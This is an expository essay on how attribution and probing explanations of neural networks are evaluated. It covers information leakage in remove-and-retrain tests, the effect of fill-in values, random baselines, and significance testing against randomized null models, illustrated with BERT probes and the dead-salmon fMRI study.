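A retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A correct method highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey hole on that side. The retrained network can still tell the side from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the correct method scores badly.

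Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side largely determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. ROAR is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The term $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask alone. The last term can cancel it only if the altered image hides the mask. When every removed pixel has the same grey value, the mask is plainly visible, so the last term is zero.

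The leak can be large. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022), a preprint of the same work, describes a network trained on CIFAR10 masks without pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy for one method's masks, compared with 85% for networks given the full images.

This leakage makes the comparison with random attributions unfair. A random mask contains no information about the label, so leakage raises accuracy for real methods but not for the random floor. Leakage may explain some of the poor results that Hooker and colleagues found, although the CIFAR10 experiment can't show how much.

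Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to see. They ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and once by removing the lowest-scoring first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.09 with a constant grey filling and 0.59 with the new one. Retraining made little difference to the new rankings, so the team dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 100 minutes to 42 seconds. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one with ordinary SmoothGrad moved from last to first when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, and the VarGrad version came last. This is nearly the opposite of what Hooker and colleagues found on larger pictures.

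In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) train only one extra network, on inputs with randomly placed gaps, and use it to evaluate every method. The positions of the gaps are unrelated to the label during training, so the network can't learn to predict the label from them.

Hiding the gaps doesn't prevent another leak. Asking a method to explain the true label gives it information that random attributions never receive. Suppose a patient's discharge summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain", and the patient is later readmitted. An explanation of "readmitted" may leave out the word "denies", and the remaining words make readmission look more likely than the full summary does. In experiments with heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, the top features of many methods predicted the true label better than the complete input did. Explaining the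 model's predicted label instead prevents this on average, although an explanation can still make that label look too certain.

### Redundant features and solid patches

Suppose the hospital's table records blood pressure in two columns, each in a different unit, and the model uses only one of them. A correct attribution gives that column all the credit. If the analyst removes it and trains a new model, the new model uses the other column and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution appears worthless. If the analyst kept the original model instead, removing the column would change its output and the attribution would score well.

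Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they look at several removal levels. This can reveal redundancy, but the retrained network is still a different model from the original, so ROAR is closer to a test of truth to the data than of truth to the model. Someone who wants to debug a particular network needs a test of truth to the model.

The shape of the removed area also matters. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A plausible cause is that a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't infer the middle of a large hole. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, as did their random control. Part of the large advantage that squared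 SmoothGrad and VarGrad have over chance may therefore come from removing solid patches, wherever those patches are. Random patches of a similar size would be a better floor for such maps.

### The value that replaces a deleted pixel

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studies the fill-in, the value that a deletion test puts in place of a removed pixel. "Baseline" in the title means this value. The paper shows that even for a linear model, the best attribution method depends on the fill-in.

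For the model $F(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, the input (0.6, 0.9) gives an output of 2.7. Replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 1.8, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it by 0.9. If the replacement is instead random noise between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5, the expected drop is 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. The choice of replacement therefore changes which feature is better to remove first, even though the model and input are the same.

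| Fill-in | Area, $x_1$ first | Area, $x_2$ first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.125 | 1.575 | 1.35 |
| Noise between 0 and 1 | 2.375 | 2.325 | 2.35 |

Gradient times input ranks $x_1$ first. It beats the random average by 0.225 when the fill-in is zero but falls 0.025 short when the fill-in is noise. In general, if the fill-in has an average value of $c_i$, the best deletion order for a linear model ranks features by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$. These are the scores that integrated gradients gives with $c$ as its reference input, so a deletion test favours methods whose reference input matches the test's fill-in.

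Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE are optimal for a fill-in of zero. They also claim that the plain gradient is optimal when the test adds noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, but their proof has a sign error. Such noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so removing the features with the largest weights first gives the highest deletion area instead of the lowest. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the fill-in.

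They also computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50. They used 11 fill-ins, including black, average colours, shuffled pixels and two kinds of random noise. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill-in, both for the ResNet50 and for a vision transformer, which has a different design. A margin over random attributions therefore holds for the fill-in used to measure it, and an evaluator who changes the fill-in has to measure the floor again.

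Insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet50, but that is not necessarily an advantage. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were very unlike the network's training data, judging by its internal activations. A method may score well on such images by quickly restoring something that resembles the training data, whether or not it found the features the network uses.

A good fill-in should remove information without making the picture unfamiliar, and the team found a trade-off between the two. Removal can go badly, as in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, where blacking out part of a field in a satellite image raised a network's probability for agricultural land from 0.90 to 0.99. The probability was still 0.38 with most of the image black.

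Using a generative model to fill the gaps with plausible content has the opposite problem. In an example from Picard and colleagues, the model restores nearly the same picture whether the mask consists of random pixels or follows a more structured pattern, so the two masks would get similar deletion scores. A good ranking could then score no better than a random one. The team instead searches for an image that produces zero activation just before the network's last layer and uses it to fill the gaps. This gives a better trade-off, but each network needs its own image.

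### Scores that a random map can win

Scoring random attributions also tests the quality score itself. They should score in the middle of the scale in a deletion test, but in other tests they can get the best score, depending on how the evaluator samples them.

| Quality score | Same random map for every input | New random map each time |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or insertion area | Chance level on average | Chance level on average |
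| Stability when the input changes slightly | Perfect | Poor |
| Change after randomizing the weights | Worst possible | Close to the best |
| Difference between the maps for two labels | Worst possible | Close to the best |

A stability metric compares the explanations of an input and a slightly altered copy, and gives a higher score when they differ less. It doesn't check whether the explanation is correct, so an explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score. The randomization tests showed that metrics that reward change have the opposite weakness, since an explanation can score well just by changing.

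The satellite study compares ten metrics and finds that those for robustness and randomization are more stable than those for fidelity. This is useful when choosing a metric, but a stable metric can still give an uninformative map a good score. Random attributions can't serve as a floor for metrics that do this. An evaluator can still report the score of random attributions, so that readers see when meaningless maps match a method's good result.

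### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

Averaging over many random orders is expensive, because each one requires a complete deletion test. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose a single comparison with the explanation turned upside down. The feature with the highest attribution score gets the lowest, the second highest gets the second lowest, and so on. The scores (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) become (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). With $Q$ as a quality score for which higher is better, the quality gap estimate is

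$$\text{QGE} = Q(e) - Q(e^{\text{inv}}).$$

The usual comparison with $K$ random explanations $r_1, \dots, r_K$ is

$$Q(e) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(r_k).$$

Comparing an explanation's deletion order with random orders and comparing it with its own reverse both try to place the explanation among all the possible ones without testing them all. For an additive model, the two comparisons are equivalent. In the hospital example, the correct order has an area of 0.18 and its reverse has an area of 0.32, and their average is exactly the floor of 0.25. Any order and its reverse have this average, because a column deleted early in one is deleted equally late in the other. The gap of 0.14 is therefore twice the correct order's margin over chance, and finding it takes two deletion tests instead of dozens.

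Real networks are not additive, so Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the gap on networks trained on two tables, with nine and ten columns. With so few columns, they could evaluate every order, up to 3.6 million per input. For five inputs from each table, they checked whether the gap ranked the orders as the original quality score did. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, averaged 0.70 on one table and 0.74 on the other. At 0.70, the two rankings put 85% of pairs in the same order. Comparing with random explanations instead took more than six of them to reach the same agreement. The team also reports that the gap makes existing quality scores more statistically reliable.

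The advantage over random explanations depends on how the evaluator uses them. If the evaluator compares every explanation of an input with the same random ones, the subtraction lowers each score by the same amount, so $\tau$ is exactly 1. Agreement can drop only when each explanation gets its own random draws. Within a single input, the original score already ranks the explanations, and the gap gets 15% of the pairs wrong in the first table. The gap is mainly useful for comparing different inputs, because the same deletion area may be excellent for one photograph and ordinary for another.

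Interactions between features can also make the gap misleading. Suppose a model outputs 1 when feature A or B (or both) is present, while C and D have no effect. If a method ranks the features A, C, D, B, the output stays at 1 until the last feature is deleted, whether deletion follows that order or its reverse. The gap is therefore zero, which suggests an explanation of average quality. But the deletion area is 0.875, the worst possible, while the average over all orders is 0.71. Comparing the ranking with enough random orders would show that it is worse than average.

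The inverse test, insertion, doesn't remove the effect of the fill-in either. Inserting features from the highest score down is the same as deleting them from the lowest score up, provided both tests use the same fill-in. The insertion area minus the deletion area is then the gap between the two deletion orders. Picard and colleagues examined this difference for 12 methods and 10 fill-ins and found that the ranking still depended on the fill-in, although other researchers had proposed the difference as a more stable metric.

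## From one noise score to a significance test

In the earlier pointing-game example, a method scored 70% with a trained network and 65% with randomized weights. A new draw of random weights would give a different second score. If twenty randomized networks scored between 63% and 67%, the trained network's score would be clearly higher than theirs. If they scored between 50% and 80%, the five-point gap would mean very little. Testing only one randomized network doesn't show how widely the scores vary.

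To find out how much the null scores vary, the experimenter has to redraw whatever the null condition randomizes, whether that is the static, the weights, the order of the labels or the attribution scores. Testing one randomized network on a thousand photographs would estimate that network's average score quite precisely, but it would show little about how much the score varies from one set of random weights to another.

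### Sixteen active voxels in a dead fish

The dead salmon shows how a chance result can pass an apparently strict threshold. An MRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each every few seconds. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) compared each voxel's signal while photographs were on the screen with its signal during rest. It counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 1,000 tests. Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. Because the study compared photographs with rest, not one emotion with another, Méloux and colleagues go too far when they write of brain regions "predictive of social emotions".

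With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Sixteen is twice that, and if the voxels were independent, 16 or more would pass less than 1% of the time. But the analysis had smoothed the images, which spreads each voxel's signal over its neighbours, so false alarms tend to cluster. It also didn't correct for autocorrelation (the tendency of each measurement to resemble the one before), which can make individual p-values too small. A calculated null distribution can be wrong when assumptions such as independence fail, which is one reason to measure it instead.

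The team then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections. One limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests, and the other limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the findings. No voxel was active under either correction, even when the limit was as loose as 25%.

Such corrections were available in every major software package, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant articles (74%) in the journal *NeuroImage* for 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. Many researchers relied instead on a stricter threshold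 and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced significant clusters in pure noise almost every time.

### A p-value from randomized models

Méloux and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, propose a similar discipline for explanations of neural networks. Their null hypothesis is that the explanation arises from random computation. The test has four steps:

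1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, with higher values for a better fit, and compute it for the real model. Call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Build $B$ null models, for example by drawing new random weights $B$ times.
3. Run the whole explanation method on each null model and compute its statistic $T_b$.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real one, and compute

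$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

As with noise columns used as a threshold, a real model exchangeable with the $B$ null models ranks first among them with probability $1/(B+1)$. The added 1 counts the real model alongside the null models. Without it, a real model that beat all 20 null models would get a p-value of zero, although it would have a 1 in 21 chance of doing so by luck.

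The number of null models limits how small the p-value can be. This matters with several tests, because the Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to control the family-wise error rate, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The table shows the limits for someone who tests 12 layers of a network.

| Null models | Smallest possible p | After correction for 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 0.57 |
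| 99 | 1/100 = 0.010 | 0.12 |
| 239 | 1/240 ≈ 0.0042 | 0.05 |

With 20 null models, a layer that beat all of them would still fail the corrected test, no matter how large the margin. The test needs at least 239 null models before any of the 12 layers can reach the 5% level.

Méloux and colleagues point out that the test is valid for any number of null models $B$, which only sets the resolution. But a small $B$ leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a null model would do as well as the real one. If none of 20 null models does as well, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 17%. If none of 99 does, the upper end falls to 3.7%.

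They also write that when every weight is randomized, no dead-salmon artefacts can remain. This claim is too strong because a researcher who tests enough layers, units or methods at the 5% level will still find some by chance.

### What a probe can read from random BERT

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to see whether it can detect a property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive. Probes don't produce attribution scores, so the results aren't direct evidence about integrated gradients or SHAP.

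In the first experiment, researchers averaged the activations of each of 1,000 film-review sentences at every layer of BERT. They trained a linear probe for each layer and measured its accuracy by cross-validation, in which every sentence is tested by a probe that did not see it in training. They repeated this with 20 copies of BERT with new random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained network were much more accurate than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random networks.

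BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. With 20 null models, a layer reaches the 5% level only if it beats all of them, since a single random network that does as well raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also showed a clear upward trend across the later layers. Reporting only which layers passed would hide this trend. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *Go Figure* about brain images that hide every result below the threshold. In one example, such an image shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. When they fade the weaker results instead of deleting them, a similar response appears on the left.

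In the second experiment, the researchers trained probes to label the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences, again using BERT and 20 random copies. The probes on BERT did well compared with always guessing the most common label, but only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, and by a much smaller margin. A probe on a random network can still label many words correctly because words remain identifiable after passing through random layers, as in the randomized transformers of Heap and colleagues. For example, "the" is always a determiner, so a probe that recognizes the word can label it correctly.

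The middle layers could not have passed a Bonferroni correction with so few null models. If no layer differed from the random networks and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 44% chance of at least one layer passing without the correction. But earlier work also found that part-of-speech information peaks in the middle layers, which makes a lucky result less likely.

A third experiment tested whether a probe on Pythia-160M, a small language model, could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The null models kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them. This is a harder comparison, because the embeddings alone let a probe do much better than guessing. The trained model's final layers still beat the null models by about 25 standard deviations (a z-score of about 25). With 20 null models, however, the Monte Carlo p-value is still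 1/21. Getting a smaller p-value requires either running more null models or assuming a shape for the null distribution and relying on that assumption far out in the tail.

### Repeating the search as well as the measurement

The experimenter can correct for testing 12 layers with 20 null networks instead of 239 by recording only each null network's highest score across its layers. A layer of the trained network that beats all 20 of these scores has a corrected p-value of 1/21. The correction works because each null network has the same 12 chances to score high as the trained one. If some layers tend to score higher in every network, the experimenter should first subtract each layer's average over all 21 networks. Otherwise, the layer with the highest scores will set the threshold for the rest.

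*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features (2026)* applies this idea to the tens of thousands of candidate units in a sparse autoencoder. For each unit, it takes the difference in average activation between two labelled groups. The largest difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

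The choice of statistic mattered in that test. Dividing each difference by the unit's standard deviation, which might seem to make units easier to compare, gave a larger statistic with shuffled labels than with the real ones. Under shuffled labels, the standard deviations mostly reflected reconstruction noise.

When a search for the best explanation involves more than taking a maximum, the null runs have to repeat the whole search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers (2026)* looks for the places inside a language model where evidence takes effect. Its null runs swap the "high" and "low" labels within matched pairs, then use the same shortlisting, step-by-step selection and thresholds as the real run. It also evaluates the selected set on pairs that were not used to select it. This avoids an error that Bennett and colleagues distinguish from multiple testing: choosing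 voxels because they correlate strongly with something, then reporting that correlation as the size of the effect.

The same applies to attributions. If an evaluator tries five methods on a trained network and reports the best score, they should also try all five in each null run and keep the best. Otherwise they would be comparing the best of five scores from the real network with a single score from each null network.

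### An exact attribution method gets p = 1

For attribution methods, Méloux and colleagues suggest using the correlation between attribution scores and the actual effects of interventions as the statistic $T$, which makes $T$ a fidelity metric. Combining this metric with randomized networks gives a perverse result.

Consider a method that sets each feature to zero in turn and uses the change in the output as its attribution score. If the evaluator's intervention is also to set features to zero, the attribution scores and the effects are the same numbers. Their correlation is 1 for the trained network and 1 for every random network whose effects vary from feature to feature. All $B$ null models therefore tie with the real one, and

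$$p = \frac{1+B}{B+1} = 1.$$

Gradient times input gives the same result for linear models, as it did on the noise input in the earlier example. Adding more null models would not help, because an exact method cannot do better on the trained network.

A less accurate method can easily pass. Suppose its scores correlate with the effects at 0.6 in the trained network and at between 0.3 and 0.5 in 20 random ones. Its p-value is 0.048, so it would do better on the test than the method that is always right. If the random networks were closer to linear than the trained one, the correlations might be higher in the random networks, and the same method would fail even though it explained the trained network just as well.

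The exact method's p-value can also depend on how the evaluator scores an undefined correlation. *Playing the network backward (2026)* describes a randomized ResNet-50 whose output no longer depended on the image patches that LIME and a version of SHAP switch on and off. Every intervention in such a network has zero effect, so the correlation between attributions and effects is undefined. The paper uses a different score, the similarity between maps, and sets it to zero when a map is constant. If an evaluator did the same for the correlation, and all 20 random networks had stopped responding in this way, the exact method would score 1 on the trained network and 0 on the others, and its p-value would drop from 1 to 0.048.

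The formula isn't at fault, since a p-value of 1 correctly indicates that the method describes the trained network no more accurately than it describes random ones. But an accurate description of a random network isn't a false discovery. The probing experiments avoid this problem because they tested whether BERT had learned something, and a random network that supports an equally accurate probe is evidence that it hadn't. Comparison with random networks can't show whether an attribution is accurate.

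Méloux and colleagues describe the general error as a mismatch between the quantity estimated and the claim made about it. They also recommend choosing null models to suit the claim, including networks with only one block randomized and partially trained networks. For fidelity, though, these all have the same defect, because an exact method is exact on all of them.

### Choosing the null and the statistic together

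To test whether attribution scores describe a model better than chance, the evaluator can keep the trained model and the input fixed and shuffle the scores among the features. The hospital patient's four columns can be ranked in 24 orders, few enough to run a deletion test on all of them. The correct order has the lowest area of the 24, so its p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. The earlier poor ranking, with smoking first, has an area slightly better than average. Ten of the 24 orders, including this one, do at least as well, so its p-value is 10/24, or 0.42.

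With three columns there would be only six possible orders, so even a perfect ranking could not get a p-value below 1/6. The evaluator would then have to average the deletion area over many patients, shuffling each patient's scores separately. Averaging also makes the result a test of the method rather than of one patient's explanation.

Random networks become useful again if the claim is that a method reveals what a model learned in training. The statistic must then measure something that only a trained model should show. For the bird photographs of Zhou and colleagues, it could be the share of attribution inside the altered region, which should be nearly 100% for a correct method applied to a trained network. For random networks, the share would probably be near the chance level of 40%, unless a watermark's sharp edges drew more attribution. The correct method would get the smallest possible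 p-value, but SHAP, at 69%, might well get the same p-value, so the evaluator should also report the shares.

The usual criterion for the weight test on attribution maps is looser. Sarpong and Commey say that the maps "should change substantially", but give no number. *Playing the network backward* applies the test to a range of attribution methods and averages the similarity of the maps over 565 photographs. Using so many photographs gives a stable average for each pair of networks, but it doesn't measure the variation between random networks.

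Its null networks are also only partly random. In the vision transformer it tests, the normalization layers, the position information and the part of the attention mechanism that determines which patches exchange information keep their trained values. A correct map could therefore still reflect some of what the model learned, for the reason Binder and colleagues gave about intact layers. A significance test against these networks would measure what the randomized weights had contributed, which is narrower than testing whether the explanation depends on training.

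Both cases require several random networks. *GNN-VIEW* used five for its weather model. That is enough to show roughly how much random models differ, but a significance test with five null models cannot give a p-value below 1/6.
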